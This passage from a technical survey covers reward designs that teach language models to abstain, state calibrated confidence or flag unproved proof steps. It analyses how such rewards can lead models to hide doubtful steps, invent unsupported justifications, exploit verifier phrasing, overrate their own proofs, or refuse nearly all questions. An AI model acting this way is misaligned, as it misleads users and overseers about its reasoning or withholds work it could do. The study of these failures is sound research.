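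The transfer tests change the subject matter but keep the same kind of gap. Qiu and colleagues tested GRIL on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, again deleting premises to create the test problems. Detection and success both improved, and the smallest model's success on CommonsenseQA rose by more than 18 points. Judge-Then-Solve was trained mainly on mathematics, and its results above include questions on history and medical diagnosis, but those questions also lacked necessary information. These are encouraging signs that models learn more than the surface features of arithmetic problems with deleted premises.

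Gu and colleagues tested hard, solvable problems, using 450 competition questions from Omni-Math and models trained with GRPO on problems with missing premises, but without the judging format. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. The Qwen model's score rose from 86.44% to 86.89%, or two problems, and the DeepSeek model's from 76.67% to 77.78%, or five problems, so the training did no visible harm to mathematical ability. It also reduced what a language-model judge classed as unproductive hesitation by 40% in the Qwen model and 28% in the DeepSeek model. Less hesitation is welcome when a model can solve the problem, but on the problems it failed, some of that hesitation may have been the only sign of a step it could not derive. The test did not measure whether the models admitted that they were stuck.

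The habit most likely to carry over to hard steps is acting on doubt once it appears in the trace. This would help only when the model detects that it lacks a derivation, and the evidence on stated confidence suggests that it often doesn't. A missing number is easier to detect because the model can compare the question with what the calculation needs, whereas a missing derivation shows up only when an attempt fails.

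GraphLA would allow a fairly clean test of whether a model trained to stop at missing equations also stops on intact chains it usually fails, while still answering those it can solve. A small model would fail many of GraphLA's longer chains even though they are solvable, and repeated attempts would show which ones. The model would need a separate response for "I could not work this out", because "Unknown" already means that the chain is broken.

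## Rewards for abstaining

To credit a model for admitting that it can't solve a solvable problem, the reward has to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

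from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when it is more than t sure and abstain otherwise. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%. The penalties of 3 and 9 points that Kalai and colleagues stated in their prompts set it at 75% and 90%.

The penalty changes how GRPO treats the earlier group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one honest stop, if the stop now counts as an abstention. With t = 0.5, the mean reward is (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.857.

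| Response | Number in group | Advantage without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.60 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Abstention | 1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.44 |

An abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below zero, which happens when the share of attempts that are right is less than t. Here that share is two in seven, or 29%, which is under 50%. GRPO therefore compares t with the model's actual success rate on the question, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence.

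Groups with no right answers also become useful, provided they contain an abstention. If seven responses fail and one abstains, the abstention now gets an advantage of +2.65, where before all eight responses got zero. If all eight guess at the missing step and fail, they all get a reward of −1 and the model learns nothing. If one of the seven guesses happens to be right, it still gets a larger advantage (+2.33) than the abstention (+0.90).

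### Fixed penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this three-valued reward Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried stating the penalty in the prompt, without training. Eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points.

They then trained separate copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copy with no penalty solved 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. The copy with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, leaving 3% for wrong and malformed answers. With penalties from 1 to 5, the models abstained on roughly 60–95% of the harder puzzles but only 5–15% of the easier ones.

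On the harder problems in the MATH benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 11.4% of the time with no penalty for them. A penalty of 1 cut this to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut it to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore withheld about 25 right answers per 100 problems to avoid 3.5 wrong ones. Abstaining on these problems still gave a higher expected reward, because about 88% of the withheld answers would have been right, and with a penalty of 10 an answer needs a 91% chance of being right to be worth giving. Few users would want that trade-off for homework, though some might want it for a question about a drug dose.

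These models often abstain on problems they may well solve on another attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the puzzle model again after each "I don't know", up to 64 times in all, it solved 92.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 0.5%. Wrong answers rose to about 7%. Most of its abstentions were therefore on puzzles it could solve, so "I don't know" may not mean that a model can't derive the answer.

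In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tuned the reward for abstaining across several models and data sets. They found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Refusing because it is easier than working

A model that always abstains is never penalized, and writing "I don't know" takes much less skill than solving a problem. In the puzzle experiments, a penalty of 20 led the model to abstain on everything, and it did not recover. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to 10% as the model began solving them. A developer could not easily have predicted which penalty would be too high.

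Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a more extreme case with search agents, models that look things up over several steps before answering. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a fixed t for abstaining. This creates the same incentive as the earlier three rewards, because multiplying those by 1 − t and adding t gives these values. With t = 0.05, a model should abstain only when it is less than 5% sure, but the model they trained this way from scratch abstained on 99.9% of the questions.

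GRPO's normalisation probably contributed. In a group with seven failures and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. A model that hasn't learned to search will produce many such groups, and each one pushes it towards abstaining before it can improve.

Adding unanswerable questions was no more reliable. When they made up 30% of the training set, the model trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions. A model that had first imitated 5,000 search traces from a stronger model refused 1.8%.

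Their remedy, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets the reward for each question separately. An ordinary version of the model, trained without any reward for abstaining, first attempts every training question, which gives an estimated success rate p, with a minimum of 0.05. Abstaining on that question then earns

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers call the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the model almost never gets right, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time and 0.02 on one it gets right nine times in ten. Answering is the better choice once p exceeds about a quarter. A second term lowers the reward when the model abstains more often across a batch of questions than these estimates predict, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

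The table compares models that began by imitating the search traces, averaged over three sets of questions that require several facts.

| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all questions | Refused | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL did better than the fixed reward on both measures of accuracy. The researchers picked γ = 0.2 from six values using the same results, but 0.25 also beat the fixed reward on both, so the choice doesn't explain the gain. AWA-RL also prevented the collapse in training from scratch, where the model refused 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly.

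The method ties the reward to what a particular learner can do, as R-Tuning did for imitation. It also has the same problem of labels going out of date, because the estimates are made before the final training. The batch term corrects the overall rate of abstention but doesn't identify which questions the model has since learned to answer.

### Stating the risk tolerance in the prompt

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient when users differ in how much risk they accept. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model for all penalties. For each training problem, they drew a confidence threshold t at random between 0 and 1, told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded t, and scored it with the threshold reward.

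This failed. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever t it was given, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues had a little more success putting one of five penalties from 0 to 10 in the prompt. Their model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only over a range of 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better than the one told the varying penalties, which suggests that the latter had learned to treat the variation mainly as noise.

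If a model ignores the stated t, what it learns depends on the average reward over all values of t. With t drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty t/(1 − t) has no finite average because it grows so quickly as t approaches 1. GRPO's normalisation limits the effect of these large penalties, but they may help explain why the model abstained so readily at t = 0.

Wu and colleagues got much better results by removing the threshold t from the prompt. The model always answered and stated its confidence as a percentage, and a program withheld the answer if that percentage was below the user's t. This method requires a reward that trains the model to state its confidence accurately.

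### The Brier score and RLCR

The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, is the squared difference between a stated probability q and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a right answer. Their method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

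1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

A right answer stated with 95% confidence earns 0.9975 and a wrong one −0.9025. At 10% confidence they earn 0.19 and −0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. It has no reason to give a bad answer just because it can be certain that the answer is wrong.

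Some proper scoring rules other than the Brier score would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic score, an honest model that is 50% sure of its answer expects a reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, but it would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

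RLCR is also closely connected to the threshold rule. Wu and colleagues rescaled the threshold rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, and assumed that the program abstains whenever q is below t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly RLCR's reward. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for every risk tolerance at once. However, the model itself never gains by abstaining, because an honest guess earns p² on average, while "I don't know", scored as a wrong answer, earns at most 0.

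Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked information needed to answer them. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last two columns are averages over six other data sets.

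| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before the percentage. This helped, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, while adding the analysis to the ordinary model only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

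The calibration error of 0.03 is impressive, but it is weak evidence about individual answers. A model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer 62% confidence would have no calibration error at all. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. For flagging, separating good answers from bad ones matters more than getting the average right, and RLCR improved separation much less than calibration. The trained model's AUROC, which measures separation, was 0.69.

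Wu and colleagues obtained better separation of right from wrong answers in mathematics. On 100 very hard competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.786 after training for right answers only, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Without further training, its AUROC on the factual questions in SimpleQA also rose, from 0.561 to 0.704. But it answered only 6% of those questions correctly, and its calibration error was still 0.46.

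Poor calibration outside the training task is a weakness of Brier rewards in general. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha et al., 2026) trained a model with a Brier reward on trivia and tested it on GSM8K. Its calibration error was 33%, no better than the untrained model's 32%. Another model, trained to match a probability computed from how much its own sampled answers varied, had an error of 3%. Unlike a model trained with RLCR, the Brier model judged fixed answers and didn't learn to solve problems at the same time. A target based on agreement among samples will still miss errors that every sample shares.

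### Confidence values that models repeat out of habit

Before any such training, models tend to state the same few high confidence percentages. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when three models were sampled on mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%, although many were wrong. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR improved its calibration but not its AUROC, and it continued to use few distinct values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

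Reinforcement learning can only reward percentages that the model writes. Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 30% of the time, and it almost always writes "95%" but writes "30%" once in a thousand responses. Writing "30%" would give a better expected Brier score, 0.21 instead of 0.63 (lower is better), but a group of eight responses has less than a 1% chance of containing it. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a simplified version of the training, in which the push towards any value is proportional to how often the model already uses it.

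Their remedy is CalibSFT, a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a new confidence label halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses are right, those get 70% and the wrong ones get 20%, so the 50 labels still average 40%. The training set contains equal numbers of each label, so the model practises the whole range. It learns the percentages from all the responses but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones.

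On mathematics, starting RLCR from this model reduced calibration error from 14.5% to 8.6% and raised AUROC from 82.4 to 86.3. On other tasks, calibration error fell from 31.2% to 18.2% and AUROC rose from 69.4 to 71.3. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. Imitation works here because the labels come from the learner's own success rate. Calibration error on other tasks is still large, and AUROC there rose by only about two points, so habit explains only part of the problem.

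The models in Theron's experiments, whose stated confidence averaged at least 95% at their first errors, probably had the same habit. A reward for stating honest confidence in each step would face the same problem unless the models first learned to write lower numbers.

### Stopping partway through a trace

Thresholds and percentages usually apply to finished answers, but *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold rule at every token. It adds a stop action with a fixed reward r. A right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of continuing from any point is the probability V that the trace will end in the right answer. The model stops as soon as V falls below r. If V were known exactly, this rule would earn at least as much reward on average as letting every trace finish.

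The rule can still make a model stop too early. Suppose r = 0.4 and the model is about to try an idea that will work a quarter of the time. The chance of a right answer becomes 0.9 if the idea works and 0.1 if it fails. V = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the model stops and receives 0.4. Trying the idea first and stopping only if it fails would be worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525. Davidov and colleagues include this effect in their analysis as a possible advantage of waiting until a fixed position. The effect matters most for models that often backtrack and recover.

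In practice, the language model is left unchanged, and a small classifier estimates V from the model's activations. The classifier is trained on finished traces, with every position labelled by whether the trace's final answer was right. A cutoff is then chosen to give the desired rate of abstention.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the rule stopped 90% of its traces, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided before starting or at a fixed point. Out of 100 problems, the rule would leave about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, instead of 16 right and 84 wrong. It also saved computation, because most of the traces it stopped were still in their first half. A classifier trained on school problems worked nearly as well on competition problems as one trained on them.

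The stopping point is not necessarily where the gap is. V measures the chance of eventual success, so it can fall long after the step that caused the trouble, or on a hard problem before the model has written anything wrong. Wu and colleagues examined a similar estimate, from the part of PPO that predicts reward during training. It fell when the model identified a contradiction, started guessing or used up its space without progress, but not at the earlier error that led to the contradiction. They give only a few examples, but the result is what one would expect from an estimator trained on final outcomes.

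V can also stay high when the model writes a step it cannot derive. A model may be nearly certain that n! is never a perfect square without being able to show that 2p > n. The invented claim about gaps between primes doesn't make the final answer, 0, any less likely to be correct, so a good estimate of V should not fall when the model writes that claim.

### Bridges behind right answers and correct abstentions

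Like a plain outcome reward, RLCR does not penalize a model for inventing a reason for a step it cannot derive. Suppose the model answers 0 to the factorial question with a well-calibrated confidence of 98%, but has no proof of step 2. Stating 98% maximizes its expected reward, at 0.96. Lowering the figure to 50% to signal the missing proof reduces the expected reward to 0.73. Training therefore favors leaving doubt about a step out of the stated confidence whenever that doubt doesn't affect the answer.

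A trace that ends in an abstention can also contain bridges. A model might invent justifications for three steps, reach a contradiction at the fourth and write "I don't know". It would get the same reward of 0 as a model that stopped at the first step it couldn't derive. In the group of eight at the start of this section, the abstention's advantage of +0.44 would apply to every token of its trace, so training would make the three invented justifications more likely as well as the final "I don't know".

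## Rewards and labels for single steps

A separate reward for each step could discourage those invented justifications without discouraging the "I don't know" that follows them. The usual tool is a process reward model, which learns from labelled traces. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the standard loss over T steps is

L = −(1/T) × Σ [c_t × log s_t + (1 − c_t) × log(1 − s_t)],

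where s_t is the model's score for step t, between 0 and 1, and c_t is the label, 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The scores can only be as informative as the labels, and it isn't obvious which label "UNPROVED: 2p > n" should get.

### Human marks

Human annotators provided the first labels. *AutoPRM* (2024) repeats the definition that Uesato and colleagues used in 2022, when annotators looked for the first "significant error", meaning a step that is incorrect or that must be revised before the model can reach the right answer. Steps before the error count as correct and steps after it as incorrect. "Clearly 2p > n" would probably be labeled correct, because the claim is true and the model can still reach the answer without revising it.

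In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* used stricter instructions, which told labellers to mark a step negative unless it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations they could easily verify. Labellers would reject the false claim that primes are never far apart. But "2p > n" on its own contains no computation, so a labeller who believed it would probably accept it. Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, so they would have no reminder that the step needs a theorem.

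The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the trace has shown the claim. A good step must be checkable from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, such as recalling a basic theorem. A step that takes extensive effort to verify is bad even if it is true. Under this rule, a rater would accept 2p > n if they knew Bertrand's postulate and reject it otherwise, whether or not the step was flagged.

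### Sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with sampling. A model continues the trace from a given step several times, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. Reinforcement learning with these scores as rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%.

Suppose a trace on the factorial problem includes "2p > n" without a reason, and a model continues it eight times. Seven continuations go through steps 3 and 4 and reach the answer 0, while one contains a mistake and ends with a different answer. The step scores 7/8 = 0.875. This score doesn't depend on whether the trace has shown that 2p > n, so it rewards an unjustified step that happens to be true. A step that gave a false reason for the inequality would score about as well, since the later steps use only the inequality.

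A flagged version of the step also scores 0.875 if the flag does not affect the continuations. If the flag leads two of the seven successful continuations to stop without an answer, the score falls to 5/8 = 0.625, and training would favour the bridge over the flag. A step that ends the trace honestly scores 0.

These scores estimate the chance of eventual success, much like the V in Davidov and colleagues' stopping rule. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that this chance could be unrelated to whether the steps so far are correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that continuation scores correlate poorly with human labels, regardless of how many continuations are sampled or how capable the model that writes them is. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025)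 compared how well reward models trained on different labels found errors in solutions. Human labels worked best, although they covered only 264,000 examples. A language model's judgements came second with 860,000, and continuations came last despite having the largest data set.

### Models as judges

Later methods rely more on models that judge steps directly. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses the question "Is this step justified given the previous work?" This question is better for catching bridges, and a judge that applied it literally would reject "clearly 2p > n". The same judge would also reject "UNPROVED: 2p > n", even though that step is openly marked as unjustified.

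Other successors change how the scorer learns but still rely on final answers. *StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes out its reasoning, and derives the step labels from checked final answers. PRIME, as described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating the reward model while the main model trains. Both would probably favour true bridges for the same reason that continuation scores do.

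The same survey reports that consensus filtering, which keeps only labels that different methods agree on, can make automatic labels more reliable. But it would also tend to remove the cases that matter most for flagging. Continuations give "clearly 2p > n" a high score but a strict judge rejects it, so the filter would discard the example.

### Why right and wrong are not enough

The table shows how each kind of label would probably treat four versions of step 2.

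| Step 2 as written | Human marking | Continuations | Judge of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 2p > n from Bertrand's postulate | Correct | High | Justified |
| "Clearly 2p > n" | Probably correct | 0.875 | Not justified |
| "Primes are never far apart, so 2p > n" | Incorrect | About 0.875 | Not justified |
| "UNPROVED: 2p > n" | Probably correct | 0.875 or lower | Not justified |

None of the three gives the flag a better score than the bare assertion. If the bare assertion is labeled "correct", the model learns that asserting a true claim is enough. If it is labeled "incorrect", a true claim gets the same label as a false one, and flagging the step doesn't improve its score. A useful label would record separately whether the claim is true, whether the trace derives it, and whether the trace flags a missing derivation.

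Steps after a gap also need different treatment. Steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2, so they are sound parts of a conditional proof, but the usual convention marks everything after the first failure as incorrect. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, using labels from a proof assistant, and also removes incorrect proofs whose failing step includes a statement of the error. This filter is sensible for training an error detector, because such a statement would reveal the label, but it may also remove examples in which a model flags a gap.

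### Scoring a confidence for each step

A reward for flagging could have the model write a confidence q_t after each step and compare it with a verifier's verdict v_t. The verdict is 1 if the step follows from the problem, the earlier steps and well-known results, and 0 if it doesn't. With the Brier score, step t earns

−(q_t − v_t)².

If the verifier rejects "2p > n" stated without a derivation, the model loses far less if it gave 10% confidence than if it gave 95%, as with a wrong answer under RLCR. A low confidence therefore flags the step. The verifier must judge only the claim and ignore any words around it. Otherwise it might accept "I have not proved 2p > n", because that sentence is true.

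Used alone, this rule would favour traces that make little progress. A step that restates the question at 100% confidence earns 0, the highest possible score, so a model could score well by writing only such steps. The developer would have to add a reward for progress, such as one for a correct answer, and make sure the model can't earn it by padding the trace.

Step confidences also need to combine into a confidence for the whole proof. If a proof has five independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being valid, the chance that all five are valid is

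0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

Steps in a proof are seldom independent, so the probabilities that individual steps are valid don't determine the probability that all of them are. For example, a proof might have five steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being valid. If all five depend on the same reading of the question, they may be either all valid or all invalid, in which case the chance that all are valid is 0.9. If at most one can be invalid, the chance is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

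The model can avoid this problem by stating its confidence in each step assuming the earlier ones are valid. The product of these confidences is then exactly the chance that the whole chain is valid, even if the steps depend on each other. This also suits conditional proofs, since the model can give step 2 a confidence of 10% and steps 3 and 4 nearly 100%. But the verifier must judge steps 3 and 4 as if step 2 were valid. *Verify to Amplify* places no requirement on its verifier after a faulty step, so a verifier trained that way might not be able to do this.

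Wu and colleagues built a similar scheme without a verifier for steps. Their model reasons privately, then writes a solution in separate steps with a confidence for each, so that an interface can highlight the uncertain ones. They keep doubtful steps because replacing one with "I don't know" would often make the solution incoherent. They don't score the private reasoning, because a sound step that identifies an earlier error can make success look less likely.

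This method trains its step confidences only on whether the final answer is right. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, highlighting claims improved the ratio of right to wrong material by 0.183 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusing whole answers improved the corresponding ratio for answers by 0.806. On the factorial problem, the training would raise confidence in "2p > n" whenever the final answer is right, whether or not the solution proves it.

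Adding a verifier would fix this only if its verdicts were good. Suppose it accepts 95% of sound steps and 20% of bridges. The model then scores best by reporting 95% confidence in sound steps and 20% in bridges, which is slightly wrong but still puts the flags in the right places. If the verifier accepts 80% of bridges that begin "by a standard result", the model scores best by reporting 80% confidence in those. A model that also earns reward for accepted steps would learn to use that phrase. *VeriGate* warns about this kind of exploitation when process reward models supply the main training signal.

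Verifiers make many mistakes on reasoning steps. In *PRO-Step* (2026), two language models labelled the same 500 samples from question-answering traces. Their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 on answer steps but 0.12 on reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, and the models had to decide whether each one added useful information, which is a vaguer question than whether it was valid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to check 30 steps that their labels classed as unjustified assumptions, and it judged 13 sound.

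### StepGap

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, come closest to rewarding a model directly for how it handles a gap. Their model answers questions that require several facts, searching Wikipedia as it goes. After each step, a checker compares the model's claim with the retrieved evidence and looks for three kinds of gap. In a contradicted claim, the evidence conflicts with the step, or the step pursues the wrong question. With irrelevant evidence, the search found material about something else. With a missing bridge, the evidence is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. (A step with a "missing bridge" is one that bridges a gap without support.)

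In one of their examples, the question is whether Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and Elfie Pertramer came from the same country. The model finds that Kuhn was a British physicist and Pertramer a German actress, and answers no. But Kuhn was born in Germany, so the answer is yes. The checker labels the conclusion a missing bridge, because "British physicist" doesn't establish which country Kuhn came from.

The reward for a step depends on the label, and a further reward depends on what the model does next:

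| Label | Reward for the step | Reward for a repair in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | +0.20 | None |
| Missing bridge | −0.05 | +0.10 for a new search |
| Irrelevant evidence | −0.10 | +0.10 for a new search |
| Contradicted claim | +0.05 | +0.15 for retracting the claim |

Ignoring a gap reduces the reward by 0.15, and repeating nearly the same search reduces it by 0.05. A correct final answer earns 1. A contradicted claim followed by a retraction with no gap earns 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40, the same as two steps without gaps, so the model loses no reward by making a claim and then withdrawing it. A missing bridge followed by a new search with no gap earns 0.25.

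Ji and colleagues chose the small bonus for a contradicted claim because a penalty led the model to reduce contradictions by making vaguer claims that were harder to check. With the bonus, contradictions became more common at first and then declined as the model learned to avoid them. A reward for flagging proof steps is likely to create a similar problem if it penalises every gap the verifier finds, since the model then has a reason to hide its gaps.

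Ji and colleagues trained models with GRPO and measured the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and three training runs.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Added reward for steps without gaps | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Added rewards by type of gap | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| Added rewards by type of gap and for repairs | 35.4 | 25.4 |

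The full reward raised Qwen's score by 3.3 points but lowered Llama's by 2.7. Ji and colleagues had tuned the reward values on Qwen, and they suspect that other models need different ones. Qwen gained 5.6 points in a comparison of single runs, but the average over three runs is more reliable.

The gain is notable because the checker is weak. On 181 steps labelled by people, its balanced accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its precision and recall imply that it also reported gaps in about 40% of the steps that people judged sound. It reported a gap in 12 of the 13 questions that the model answered correctly. Ji and colleagues interpret these as cases where the model was right without adequate evidence, but some are probably false alarms. The data contain only nine missing bridges, the type closest to an underivable step, and the annotators agreed less on those than on the other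 types.

StepGap mainly teaches a model to repair gaps that the checker finds. The model reports doubt when it retracts a claim, which the reward detects from phrases such as "wait" or "I was wrong". It can also state that something "cannot be determined". If the evidence supports that statement, it earns +0.20, the same as a supported claim. This directly rewards admitting a gap, but fewer than ten steps in the evaluation reached that part of the checker, so the effect of this reward is unknown.

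The method would be hard to transfer to proofs because it depends on evidence. A small language model can often determine whether a quotation supports a claim, but determining whether 2p > n follows from step 1 requires mathematical reasoning. A search might still fill this gap by finding Bertrand's postulate. When no search helps, StepGap does not reward the model for continuing under a stated assumption.

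### RL-ARC

In Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, the model states two confidences at the end of its response, c_a for the answer and c_r for the reasoning as a whole. The reward is RLCR's, minus a further penalty:

- 0.4 × (c_a − c_r)² if the answer is right
- 0.15 × c_r² if the answer is wrong

Lee and Lee intend this to stop a model from being confident in an answer when its reasoning is poor. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model answers the factorial question correctly with 98% confidence but honestly reports only 30% confidence in its reasoning, because it has no proof of step 2. The penalty is 0.4 × 0.68² = 0.18. If it reports 98% confidence in its reasoning as well, the penalty is zero.

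If the answer has a 98% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 97.7% confidence in the answer and 97.0% in the reasoning. This holds whether the trace proves step 2, asserts it without proof, or supports it with a false claim. The stated confidence in the reasoning therefore mostly reflects the model's confidence in the answer.

RL-ARC improved the answer confidences. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, calibration error on other kinds of question was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.18, but it rose only to 0.19 when Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the stated confidences among the answers. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from a better overall spread of confidences rather than from matching each one to its answer. Matching mattered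 more on other questions, where shuffling raised the error from 0.16 to 0.19.

Lee and Lee also report that confidence in the reasoning became better calibrated. For this test, a language model judged the reasoning by whether it supported the correct answer. A factorial proof with a bridge at step 2 would probably pass, since it supports the correct answer, 0. RL-ARC teaches a model to report doubt as a number, but that number applies to the whole response and doesn't identify which step is doubtful.

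### CASPO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use token probabilities instead of stated percentages in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*. Their method, CASPO, measures confidence in a step by the average entropy of the model's predictions for the tokens in that step. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

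CASPO then trains the model to prefer one step in each of a set of pairs. If the model gives a correct step low confidence, it is trained to prefer that step to a more probable alternative. If a step is incorrect, the model is trained to prefer a correct one. CASPO leaves out correct steps that the model already writes with confidence. Another language model labels steps as correct or incorrect, although the paper at one point describes it as checking only final answers.

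After training, entropy differed much more between correct and incorrect steps. In a Qwen2.5-7B model, average entropy before training was 0.38 for correct steps and 0.42 for incorrect ones, and afterwards it was 0.22 and 0.88. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.4% to 50.6%. It reached 56.1% when the model also explored several continuations and dropped those whose combined confidence fell below a threshold. Combined confidence is the product of the confidence values for each step, so with a threshold of 0.6 the method would drop a path after five steps at 0.9 each.

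CASPO teaches a model to avoid doubtful steps, not to report them. The words "Wait" and "Let's", which Chen and colleagues counted as signs of self-checking, became less common or levelled off during training. A program could still use the clearer entropy signal to flag steps for a reader. This might work well for false steps, but it would work less well for true steps that the model can't derive. If a model writes "2p > n" with low confidence, the evaluator will probably mark it correct, and CASPO will train the model to write it with more confidence. If the more probable alternative was "UNPROVED: 2p > n", the training will also make that flag less likely.

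## Rewarding an honest assessment of one's own proof

A developer can also have the model assess its proof after writing it, and give a separate reward for an accurate assessment that admits any gaps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They had found that a model asked to write a proof and judge it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

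### A verifier and a check on the flaws it reports

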